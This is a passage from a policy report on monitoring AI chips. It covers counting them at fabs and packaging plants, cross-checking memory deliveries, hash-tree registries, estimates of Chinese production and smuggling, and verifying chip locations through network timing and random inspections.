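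Such reviews would not require access to homes. The Pluralis run had a public dashboard, and the company's admission service checked every machine's hardware and software, assigned it a stage of the model and could exclude it. A government could supervise a project like this by requiring reports from the organiser, as it would from a cloud company, rather than from the hundreds of people who lent their machines.

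## Counting AI chips where they are made

Nearly all data-center AI chips pass through a handful of factories, so an inspector at the right point on the production line could count them before anyone could resell them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of enforcement proposals, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this part of an international agreement is technically solvable today. There are so few sites that governments could monitor all of them or, in the worst case, halt production.

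### The production line

A fabrication plant, or fab, starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. Lithography machines project circuit patterns onto it, layer by layer, until the wafer holds dozens of identical processors, called dies. The fab tests the dies while they are still on the wafer. Memory makers build high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips. Advanced packaging joins the working dies to the memory stacks, and other companies then test the finished chips and install them in servers.

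| Step | Firms that matter | Records they already keep | What a monitor could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML, for the most advanced type | Deliveries and service visits | Machines in each fab |
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of advanced capacity; Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China | Wafer numbers, designs, customers | Finished wafers of each AI design |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Test results and shipments | Stacks sent to each packaging plant |
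| Advanced packaging | TSMC, for nearly all high-end chips | Parts used, packages that failed | Packages started and finished |
| Final testing | A few companies, mostly in Taiwan | A result for each chip | Chips that pass, by identifier |
| Server assembly | A dozen or so large firms, such as Foxconn, Quanta and Supermicro | Board and server serial numbers, buyers | Chips installed, and first destination |

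AI chips use almost all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, but only a minority of its advanced wafers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the wafers. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a longer account of the same research, gives 90 percent for memory, 87 percent for packaging and 10 percent for wafers, partly because it assumes a shorter delay between making a wafer and selling the chip. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's newest wafers than all four designers combined.

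A count of all advanced wafers is therefore a poor guide to the number of AI chips, and outsiders can't be certain even of that count. Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from its 3-nanometre process, one of its most advanced, by an estimated price per wafer and gets 1.28 million wafers for 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated 1.19 million. The 8 percent difference between these figures equals about a quarter of all the wafers that the four designers used for AI chips that year.

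TSMC knows how many wafers of each design it has processed, but it may not know who will end up with them. In 2024, analysts took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a die that TSMC had made, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. A Chinese company called Sophgo had ordered matching dies. The Center for Strategic and International Studies later reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these dies this way. TSMC's wafer count could have been accurate throughout, so a monitor also needs to check who the customers are and what their designs do.

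Packaging is a better place to count. It has its own wafers, on which TSMC assembles many chips at once. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so outsiders rely on analysts' estimates, which put it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025. The bank UBS expects Nvidia to need 678,000 in 2026, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA's CoWoS Demand Is Expected to See a Massive Yearly Rise*.

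The supply chain stops being concentrated at server assembly, where finished chips go to many companies in several countries. A monitor who waited until this step would have far more sites to visit, but it is the first step with records of where the chips are going.

### From wafers to finished chips

Nvidia's B200 is a convenient example of how a wafer count becomes a chip count. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a chip taken from a Supermicro server, with two very large dies and eight stacks of memory from SK Hynix. Assume that each die covers 800 square millimetres. The usable part of a wafer has room for about 85 dies by area, but rectangles do not fill a circle, so only about 62 complete ones fit. Assume also that 60 percent of the dies work and that 90 percent of packages survive assembly. For 10,000 wafers:

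1. 10,000 wafers × 62 dies = 620,000 dies
2. 620,000 × 60% = 372,000 working dies
3. 372,000 ÷ 2 = 186,000 packages started
4. 186,000 × 90% = 167,400 finished chips

Each wafer yields about 17 chips, and the whole batch equals roughly 420,000 H100s.

The weakest number here is the yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI gives 50 to 85 percent as typical for advanced processes, with lower values for larger dies. The same wafers would produce 139,500 chips at a 50 percent yield and 195,300 at 70 percent. The difference is equivalent to about 140,000 H100s, enough for a large training run. Manufacturers also treat yields as trade secrets, so a manufacturer that wanted to hide chips could report more broken dies than it had.

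The memory makers' records provide a check on the declared yield. Suppose the true yield was 65 percent and the manufacturer declared 60. It would have 31,000 undeclared dies, enough to start 15,500 packages and finish 13,950 chips, equal to about 35,000 H100s. Each package needs eight memory stacks, so the declared production would account for 1,488,000 stacks, while the memory makers would report delivering 1,612,000. Dividing the difference of 124,000 stacks by eight and allowing for failed packages gives the 13,950 undeclared chips.

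Packaging wafers offer another check. If 16 packages fit on each wafer, the declared production needs 11,625 wafers and the true production about 12,600. To hide the difference, the manufacturer would have to falsify its yield and packaging records and persuade memory companies in other countries to falsify their delivery records.

A gap in the memory count can also be innocent. Chip designers buy memory months ahead, and some stacks break or fail tests. An inspector would therefore need to balance the books as an accountant does:

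missing stacks = opening stock + deliveries − stacks in finished chips − scrapped stacks − closing stock

The calculation has to treat each chip model separately because models use different amounts of memory. Nvidia's accounts combine sales of the H100 with those of the H200, which has far more memory. To estimate the memory in each quarter's sales, Epoch AI models the shift from the H100 to the H200 with a curve based on six public data points. An inspector with access to packaging records would count each model directly.

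### Mismatches in the public figures

A similar check has already worked with public data. Epoch AI compares the world's supply of HBM with the amount the four large designers needed, and assigns the remainder to "Other". The remainder rose to 36 percent of supply, about $2.65 billion, in the last quarter of 2024, when Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling HBM before US export controls on it took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them around 7 million stacks that month, which would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The remainder fell to 15 percent in the following quarter.

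The stockpile explains perhaps half to two thirds of the gap. The rest could be ordinary demand from designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta, Microsoft and Tesla, or an error in the estimate. Public data can therefore reveal a very large diversion, especially when there is other evidence of one, but not a small one.

The packaging figures have the same problem. The four designers used about 87 percent of TSMC's capacity in 2025, which leaves more than 80,000 packaging wafers. At 16 packages per wafer, that is enough for about 1.2 million B200s, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Most of this capacity probably served other customers or stood idle while TSMC was expanding, but nobody outside the company can confirm that.

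Comparing production with sales also reveals chips that have been made but not sold. According to Epoch AI, new export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with between 600,000 and 700,000 H20s that it had made for China and couldn't sell there. Reuters reported that Nvidia also held about 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. The H200s alone equal about 4 percent of the world's AI chip total, but estimates based on revenue would not include them until they were sold. A monitor who counts chips at the factory learns of them months earlier and can ask where they are stored.

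### How a chip gets its identity

A count gives the number of chips, but tracking a particular chip requires an identifier. The most familiar is the serial number, which the manufacturer prints on a label and usually stores in the electronics. It is easy to read, even over a network, but it is also the easiest identifier to fake, because a smuggler can replace the label or alter the software that reports the number.

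The fab can also write an identifier into the silicon. While testing a wafer, its equipment permanently changes microscopic fuses in each die to record the production batch, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. nacicankaya, in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips it made*, explains that an inspector can read this identifier through test pins on the circuit board, using a standard adapter and without opening the chip. Someone could corrupt the identifier by changing more fuses, but to replace it with a chosen one, they would have to remove the package and rework the circuitry with a focused ion beam, which is slow and likely to leave traces. Inspectors may also need the chipmaker's help, since manufacturers often lock test connections before selling a product.

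A physical fingerprint relies on accidental differences between chips. When a small memory circuit switches on, each of its cells settles at 0 or 1, depending on tiny variations in how it was made. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip but is almost the same each time a given chip switches on. The manufacturer can measure the pattern at the factory, and an inspector can measure it again years later. Copying it onto another chip is extremely difficult. The pattern drifts a little with temperature and age, so the comparison has to tolerate some errors. The chip also needs circuits that let an inspector take the measurement.

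A registry would have to link several of these identifiers. A B200 package contains two dies, each with its own fused number, and sits on a board with a serial number. If the registry recorded only the board's serial number, an owner could move the chips elsewhere and show inspectors the board with broken chips on it.

### Committing to a list without publishing it

TSMC probably has a record of every AI die it has made, according to nacicankaya, who infers this from industry practice. The company hasn't confirmed it. Publishing the record would reveal production volumes and yields, which TSMC and its customers want to keep secret. But a private record can be altered. In August 2025 Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing manufacturing secrets. An insider with that kind of access might also be able to delete the records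 of smuggled chips.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, would protect the record without publishing it. It uses a hash function, which turns any piece of text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, any change to the text gives a completely different one, and nobody can practically find two texts that share a code. With four chips, the method works like this:

1. Hash each chip's record to get four codes, h1 to h4.
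2. Join h1 and h2 and hash the result to get h12. Do the same with h3 and h4 to get h34.
3. Join h12 and h34 and hash the result to get one final code, the root.
4. Publish only the root.

If there is later a dispute about the third chip, TSMC shows the inspector that chip's record along with h4 and h12. The inspector hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h34 with h12, and compares the result with the published root. A match proves that the record was on the original list, and the inspector learns nothing about the other three chips. Even for a list of ten million chips, the inspector needs only 24 codes, totaling less than a kilobyte.

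A fused identifier consists of a batch, a wafer and a position, so an outsider could uncover secret records by guessing likely identifiers and checking them against any hashes TSMC had revealed. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this.

nacicankaya proposes that TSMC publish a new root each time it adds a batch of chips, and argues that this would cost practically nothing. The same technique already protects the public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It would also be more convincing if TSMC started now, before any particular dispute, because nobody could then say that a government had pressured the company into changing the list.

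The root proves that nobody has changed the list since its publication, but a manufacturer could have left chips out from the beginning. Checking that the list is complete requires a separate count, such as the one from memory stacks. If an inspector later found an unlisted chip, the manufacturer could not secretly add it to the list. With the list in numerical order, the inspector could confirm that the chip was missing by asking for the two neighbouring entries and seeing nothing between them.

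### What a registry would record

One of the more modest proposals, from the research group Convergence Analysis, is an American chip registry, which the group examined before the 2024 election. Chip companies would register each high-end chip they made, and owners would report each transfer to the Commerce Department. The group thought registration would be easy to enforce, since Nvidia and AMD made over 95 percent of the high-end AI chips on sale and the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Requiring owners to report transfers would mean drastically expanding the rules that apply US law to foreign products made with American technology, and the group expected allies to object.

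A registry based on packaging records would automatically include the AI chips that Google and Amazon design mainly for their own data centers. These chips make up more than a quarter of the world total, and a registry that covered only companies that sell chips would miss them.

International proposals would start monitoring earlier in the supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes monitoring important materials and equipment as well as chips, and checking buyers' identities. Scher and Thiergart propose that firms document every transfer and period of storage for chip components. Inspectors would visit fabs, install cameras, interview employees and audit inventories to confirm that a plant had only the capacity it claimed and was not making undeclared chips.

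Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track chip production, but only three include inspections of fabs. The others would depend heavily on what manufacturers report. That might be enough for export controls, since TSMC has little reason to help smugglers, but it would not be enough for a treaty between rival governments, each of which might suspect the other of pressuring its manufacturers.

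Koopmanschap and Barten's version has strict rules for whatever the registry cannot cover. Inspectors would follow every chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored building. The rules would also forbid transfers to anyone outside the agreement by default and require any fab that inspectors could not track to stop production.

The entry for each chip would need only the numbers fused into its dies, the package's serial number, the model, the date and place of packaging, and the first buyer. Later owners could record transfers. None of this requires new hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chips able to meter their own use would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. By then, chipmaking may be less concentrated than it is now.

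### Chips sold before the registry began

A registry that starts at the factory misses every chip that left before the registry began. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to unidentified owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere.

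Manufacturers' archives could fill part of this gap. If TSMC has kept its old production records, a registry could list every AI chip the company has made since, say, 2020, even if the chips' locations are unknown. Inspectors would need such a list to tell whether they had found every chip. They would mark each chip as found when its owner declared it, and the unmarked entries would show how many chips were still missing and who had first bought them.

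Older chips also lose importance as long as production keeps growing. If world capacity continued to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, chips sold before the registry began would make up about 9 percent of the total after two years and 3 percent after three. Their smaller share wouldn't help much with a treaty, because there would be just as many unregistered chips as before, and they could still train a model. A treaty that stopped production would also stop the decline in their share, and governments would have to find the old chips by other means.

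### Chips made in China

China is the main producer that might refuse to take part. Neither Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, nor SMIC, its leading manufacturer, publishes production figures for them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Huawei produced about 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 600,000 of the 910C, which combines two 910B-type dies. Together these chips have about as much computing power as 530,000 H100s.

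UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese article based on Wall Street Journal reporting, reports that Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a 2026 production target of roughly 750,000, which is compatible with the higher figure because it covers only one new model, the Ascend 950PR. Even if all 1.5 million chips were as fast as the 910C, together they would match the computing power of only about 1.15 million H100s.

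The estimates for 2025 agree less well when compared with revenue. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei earned about $7.5 billion from AI processors that year. At the prices in Epoch AI's table, $15,000 for a 910B and $20,000 for a 910C, 800,000 chips would have brought in $15 billion. Huawei either sold the chips for about half those prices, kept many for itself, or made fewer than estimated.

| Method | Huawei AI chips in 2025 |
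|---|---|
| Reported revenue divided by Epoch AI's prices | About 400,000 |
| Half of the 2026 forecast in UDN | About 750,000 |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 800,000 |
| Upper ends of Epoch AI's ranges, added together | About 970,000 |

The highest figure for Huawei is more than twice the lowest, while Epoch AI's range for Nvidia's main product extends less than 20 percent above or below its central estimate. The Huawei figures also leave out several other Chinese companies that design AI chips, such as Cambricon.

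Wafer figures don't narrow the range much. UDN puts China's output of advanced wafers in 2025 at about 30,000 a month. Tom's Hardware gives 30,000 to 50,000, but includes processes too old for leading AI chips. It also reports a plan to raise capacity for the most advanced processes fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. Both articles mention a target of around half a million by 2030. The number of chips also depends directly on the yield, and outsiders don't know how far SMIC's yields are below TSMC's, only that the gap is large. Huawei is also adding two fabs, whose ownership is unclear.

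Some of Huawei's chips used dies that TSMC made for Sophgo, not dies from Chinese fabs. Those two million dies would be enough for a million 910Cs, so sales of finished Huawei chips are a poor measure of what SMIC can produce. Most of the memory was also foreign. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei needed about 5.6 million memory stacks in 2025, at four for each 910B and eight for each 910C. If SemiAnalysis is right that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in December 2024, that month's imports could have met Huawei's needs for all of 2025.

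Domestic memory will matter more as that stockpile runs out. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that CXMT, China's main producer of this type of memory, might make about two million stacks in 2026. That would be enough for 250,000 chips like the 910C, a sixth of Huawei's reported shipment plan. Huawei's newer chips use memory of its own design, so the number of stacks per chip may be different. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports that the company still faces production bottlenecks, but also that a planned DeepSeek data center in Inner Mongolia would have at least 160,000 Huawei chips. An output that is small by world standards can therefore supply several very large sites.

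### Lithography machines and memory as alternatives

If finished chips are hard to count in an uncooperative country, a monitor could track the machines that make them. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only ASML makes them. Each costs around $200 million, weighs more than 150 tonnes and depends on visits from ASML's engineers. ASML sold 44 in 2024. There are few enough EUV machines to keep a complete register, and one would be hard to resell secretly.

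A register of EUV machines would reveal very little about the number of AI chips being made. A machine that exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs 70 percent of the time and has to expose each wafer 14 times could process about 66,000 wafers a year, enough for more than a million B200s or a vast number of phone processors. At that rate, six machines could have handled all the wafers that the four large designers used for AI chips in 2025. Real fabs are less productive, but even at a third of that speed, fewer than 20 machines would have been enough. Several hundred are in use, so AI chip production could double without any change in the number of machines.

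The register would also miss China's output, because SMIC makes Huawei's chips without EUV. It uses an older generation of machines and exposes the same layer several times. There are more of these machines than EUV machines, both ASML and Nikon make them, and Chinese fabs already have many. Analysts cited by UDN expect China to need at least ten years to develop its own modern EUV machines.

Deliveries of lithography machines still give early warning of where advanced chip production could begin, because a fab takes years to build and equip. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for leading AI chips is infeasible today. If the hardware needed for a dangerous model kept shrinking, secret fabs would become possible, but they would remain larger and easier to find than the data centers that used their chips. For that reason, the paper suggests tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

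High-bandwidth memory is a much better measure of output. Three companies make nearly all of it, most of it goes into AI chips, and the number of stacks in each chip model is known, so a monitor can use deliveries to calculate the maximum number of chips that could be made. This works even for countries that refuse inspections, as long as they import their memory. The jump in deliveries to China at the end of 2024 was a sign of future chip production there, which a count of finished chips could not have shown at the time.

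But memory stacks are small enough to smuggle, and companies can store them for years. Some AI chips use other kinds of memory, and a designer could avoid the count by switching to one of these and accepting a slower chip. As CXMT grows, deliveries of foreign memory will gradually become a worse guide to Chinese chip output. Memory is still easier to monitor than finished chips where inspectors aren't allowed, but where they are allowed, the main record is better kept at the packaging plant, because each chip can already be identified there and has not yet been sold.

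## Following chips after they are sold

The maker of an AI chip deals directly only with the first buyer, and the chip often changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. How US export rules apply depends on where the chip ends up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the rules rely on officials being able to check the end user after a sale and notice diversion through third countries, but give them no means of doing either.

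### Where the record breaks

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee in December 2026 what route a chip usually takes. Nvidia sells chips to computer companies, which build them into servers and sell the servers to cloud companies and data centers. Huang called this chain "very complicated and very vast", according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export rules but sees little of what happens after the first sale. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang said the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer".

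The record of who has a chip can first be lost at the server builder. The packaging plant can identify each chip, but the builder sells servers, which have their own serial numbers. Unless the builder records which chips went into which server, nobody can later connect a chip found in Shenzhen with the company that bought the server.

The chips then pass to resellers and freight forwarders. A seller often knows the final user only from a form the buyer fills in, and a shell company with no data center can complete it as well as a real cloud business. If the servers then cross another border, the customs declaration gives their type and value but not the identities of the chips inside. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three likely routes to Chinese users: purchases by universities and research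 institutions, purchases through shell companies, and shipments through other Southeast Asian countries.

Chips can also drop out of the record after years of legitimate use. A cloud company that upgrades or goes bankrupt sells its old servers, often through brokers. An owner may write off a chip as broken when it still works.

Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, show how little a supplier can confirm about chips it has sold. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that C4ADS linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, enough for more than 100,000 chips at $40,000 each. Nvidia visited one of Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia, could not get permission to open certain boxes, and suspended shipments. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general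 counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025. That November, Huang told an interviewer that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China.

A year later he said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one". He told the Senate committee that Nvidia had no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, and Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. Nvidia may well have counted the chips in the racks correctly, but that count would not show what was in the boxes.

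### The court cases

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have brought several large cases since the summer of 2025, and the table lists their allegations. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal to authorise chips over mobile networks, describes the two California cases. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* covers the other American cases, and The Next Web (2026) covers the Taiwanese one.

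| Date | Action | Alleged goods and route |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Charges against two people in Los Angeles | Nvidia GPUs, through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia |
| November 2025 | US indictment | AI chips, through countries including Thailand and Malaysia |
| March 2026 | US charges against three people | AI chips worth billions of dollars |
| May 2026 | Raids on 12 places in Taiwan, and requests to detain three people | Nvidia servers, sent to mainland China with forged documents |
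| October 2026 | Arrest of the owner of Earthmade Computer in California | More than $300 million of servers, through Malaysia and Singapore with false end-user paperwork |

*5G CATS* notes that investigators reconstructed the California shipments from trade and payment records months or years later. In the Los Angeles case, the alleged exports began in October 2022, almost three years before the charges. Such a slow investigation can lead to smugglers being punished, but it comes too late to prevent the chips from being used while they are most valuable.

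The Earthmade indictment lists RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 gaming cards as well as A100s and H100s. A registry of data-center chips would not have included the gaming cards, though a rule on bulk purchases might have caught them.

Smuggling also remains profitable. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that a server with Nvidia's B300 chips sold for about $1 million in China, nearly double its US list price. The markup suggests that enforcement has made these servers scarce, but it also gives smugglers nearly $500,000 per server to spend on evasion.

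### How many chips have reached China

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000.

For a rough comparison, a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips entered China in three months of 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 25,000 to 33,000 chips, or 100,000 to 130,000 a year. Black-market buyers pay more per chip, so the number was probably lower.

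Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of all smuggling through the end of 2025. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's total AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 45 percent of the median estimate but less than a fifth of the top of the range.

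Trade records alone would have revealed far less. Tom's Hardware reports that C4ADS found $13.4 million worth of restricted Nvidia GPUs moving along regional trade routes between 2022 and 2025, enough to buy several hundred data-center chips. Most smuggled goods either travelled under false descriptions or took routes that these records don't cover.

The smuggled total of 660,000 H100-equivalents is 3 to 4 percent of the world's AI chips, too little to matter when forecasting the world total. But it is more than Huawei produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimate.

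### A balance for AI chips

An auditor could estimate how many chips are missing without knowing anything about smugglers:

unaccounted for = chips made − chips located − chips retired

Koopmanschap and Barten take totals from Epoch AI of 20.2 million chips made and 15.7 million traced to named owners, which provide most of the figures needed here. Nobody has a good figure for retired chips, so this estimate assumes that owners have scrapped 3 percent of the chips in every group. A low figure is plausible because most of the chips are less than two years old.

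| Item | Millions of chips |
|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 |
| Traced to a named owner and still working | −15.2 |
| Retired | −0.6 |
| Unaccounted for | 4.4 |

About 22 percent of the chips are therefore unaccounted for. Most of them probably sit openly in the data centers of smaller companies that no analyst has examined. Even if every smuggled chip were in this group, smuggled chips would make up only about 15 percent of it, based on Epoch AI's median estimate.

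The result is also very sensitive to errors because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If the production figure is 5 percent too high, the unaccounted total is too high by a million, or nearly a quarter. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error of similar size in its ownership data. It had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "Other" group, which inflated that group by about a million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling to China.

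A registry would avoid this problem because it lists chips individually. It would be weakest in its entries for retired chips, since nobody would look for a chip listed as scrapped. If owners reported 600,000 chips as scrapped and one report in ten was false, 60,000 working chips would disappear from the registry. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore proposes that officials verify the disposal of every obsolete or broken AI chip, much as they do with chemical or nuclear materials.

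### Timing a chip's reply

Marking a chip as located requires evidence of where it is. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines three kinds. A chip could report its position from satellite signals, but these seldom reach the inside of a data center, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. It could report nearby phone masts or its internet address, which are also easy to fake. The study prefers to measure how long the chip takes to answer a message:

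1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The server signs the message so that the chip can confirm where it came from.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was random.
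4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance the signal could have travelled.

Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The calculation is:

maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delays. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away. That doesn't help a smuggler, who needs a chip in China to look close to a landmark somewhere else.

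IAPS illustrates the method with measured delays between data centers, assuming that the nearest landmark is in Osaka. A signal from Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds one way, so the chip that sent it must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. A signal from Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 kilometres. That chip could be in China, so officials would investigate.

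The owner of the Shanghai chip could lease "dark fiber", spare cable that bypasses the crowded public internet. But Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres from Osaka, so even through a perfectly straight cable a signal would take 6.8 milliseconds, which is too slow to imitate the reply from Tokyo. A radio or laser link could in principle be fast enough, because signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond and would arrive after 4.5 milliseconds, but the owner would need a nearly straight chain of relays across the sea.

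Officials could rule out this trick by using 300 kilometres per millisecond in the calculation. But the calculation would then show only that the chip in Tokyo was within 1,400 kilometres of Osaka, a circle that includes Shanghai. Based on some trials with real delays, IAPS estimates that this stricter rule might wrongly fail more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are. More landmarks would reduce the problem, because a server in Tokyo would get a much faster reply.

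The method works worst near borders. Seoul is about 600 kilometres from the Chinese city of Qingdao, so a landmark in Seoul must receive a reply within 6 milliseconds to rule Qingdao out. Gdansk in Poland is only 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a landmark there must receive a reply within one millisecond. Every millisecond the chip spends on its signature adds 100 kilometres to the circle's radius. Internet routes can also be so indirect that the result is useless. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is nine times as far away.

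### Accuracy and tests on Nvidia chips

IAPS puts the accuracy of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. The best recent technique had a median error below 10 kilometres, but it needed many well-placed landmarks. These figures come from research on ordinary internet-connected computers and may not hold for AI chips inside a data center's network.

Results from the more precise methods are also easier to fake. These methods estimate a likely position from the usual relation between delay and distance, so an owner who adds different delays for different landmarks can move the apparent position. In a 2010 study that IAPS cites, such attacks moved it by up to 1,000 kilometres with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. In another study, attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks moved it by about 700 kilometres. Dark fiber can make a chip look closer than it is, because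 its signals arrive sooner than the usual relation predicts. A maximum distance is much harder to fake, though it can't show which building a chip is in.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that developers have built a rudimentary version of the network timing check for Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is working on the same principle. Manufacturers could probably add the check to existing chips by updating their firmware, the software built into the chips. Scher and Thiergart rate the method's feasibility as high and estimate that development would take two to four years, but they call its precision relatively low. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) considers network timing insufficient on its own and suggests combining it with other evidence. One option is to time signals over satellite links, though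 owners would probably have to install antennas.

### Silent chips and stolen keys

Only a chip that is switched on and connected can reply. New servers may still be in a warehouse, and some military and corporate data centers have no connection to the internet. Smuggled chips may not reply either, because a buyer in China has a strong incentive to block the messages.

Suppose the system covers a million exported chips and 2 percent are offline for ordinary reasons at any time. Officials would see 20,000 offline chips, and another 2,000 that had been smuggled would hardly change the total. Officials could require owners to explain any chip that is offline for 60 days. This would exclude most innocent cases, but a smuggler would have two months before anyone asked about the missing chips.

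IAPS also describes chips that stop working, or work more slowly, if they can't confirm their location. A smuggler would then gain nothing by blocking the messages. However, a network fault could disable computers at a hospital or bank, and foreign governments would have good reason to fear that the mechanism could be used against them in a political dispute.

The check works only if the chip's key stays secret. Anyone who extracts the key can load it onto an ordinary computer near the right landmark. That computer can then reply correctly and quickly while the chip is used in China. Each chip should have its own key, so that one theft exposes only one chip, but a flaw in a shared design could expose thousands. Recent Nvidia chips contain security processors that could hold such keys. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the H100 is secure enough against an owner who reinstalls older firmware,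 and think a reliable version of the check might need new chips.

A registry makes these attacks harder because it records where each chip should be. IAPS expects a registry and landmarks together to deter most smugglers other than governments. It accepts that a well-funded state could defeat the timing check. It compares the method to a spam filter, which is useful even though it misses the most careful senders.

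### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors can also visit a data center and look. They don't need to examine every chip if they choose which ones to see at random from the registry:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of chips missing)^(number checked)

Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips at one site but has secretly sold 500 of them, or 5 percent. If inspectors check 59 chips at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, because the chance that all 59 are present is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. For the same chance, they would need to check 299 chips if the company had sold only 100, and about 2,600 if it had sold ten.

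The number of chips inspectors must check depends on the share missing and hardly at all on the total, so 59 checks would detect a 5 percent loss nearly as reliably among a million chips as among 10,000. But 5 percent of a million is 50,000 chips, so inspectors would need far larger samples to notice the loss of a single large cluster from the world's stock.

Inspections are much more efficient when a timing check comes first. Suppose that 9,300 of the 10,000 chips reply from the right area and 700 do not reply, including the 500 that the company sold. Inspectors then need to sample only those 700, and three random checks would give them a 98 percent chance of discovering that a chip is missing.

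The calculation assumes that the owner cannot influence which chips the inspectors see. Inspectors therefore need to choose the chips themselves, arrive before the owner can borrow replacements, and read the numbers fused into the silicon rather than those on the labels. They also need to count a refusal as a failed check. Otherwise, the owner can refuse to open the boxes where the missing chips should be, and no number of checks on other boxes will reveal that they are gone.

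*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends adding officers for such visits and installing tamper-evident cameras that show whether declared chips remain in place. Cameras would make it harder to remove chips between visits. Neither cameras nor sampling can find chips at undeclared sites.

### Nvidia's location tool

Nvidia already offers software that can locate its chips. Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is mainly for operators of large data centers, who install a program that collects readings from each GPU and sends them to an Nvidia cloud service. Tom's Hardware reports that the software estimates locations partly from network delays. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

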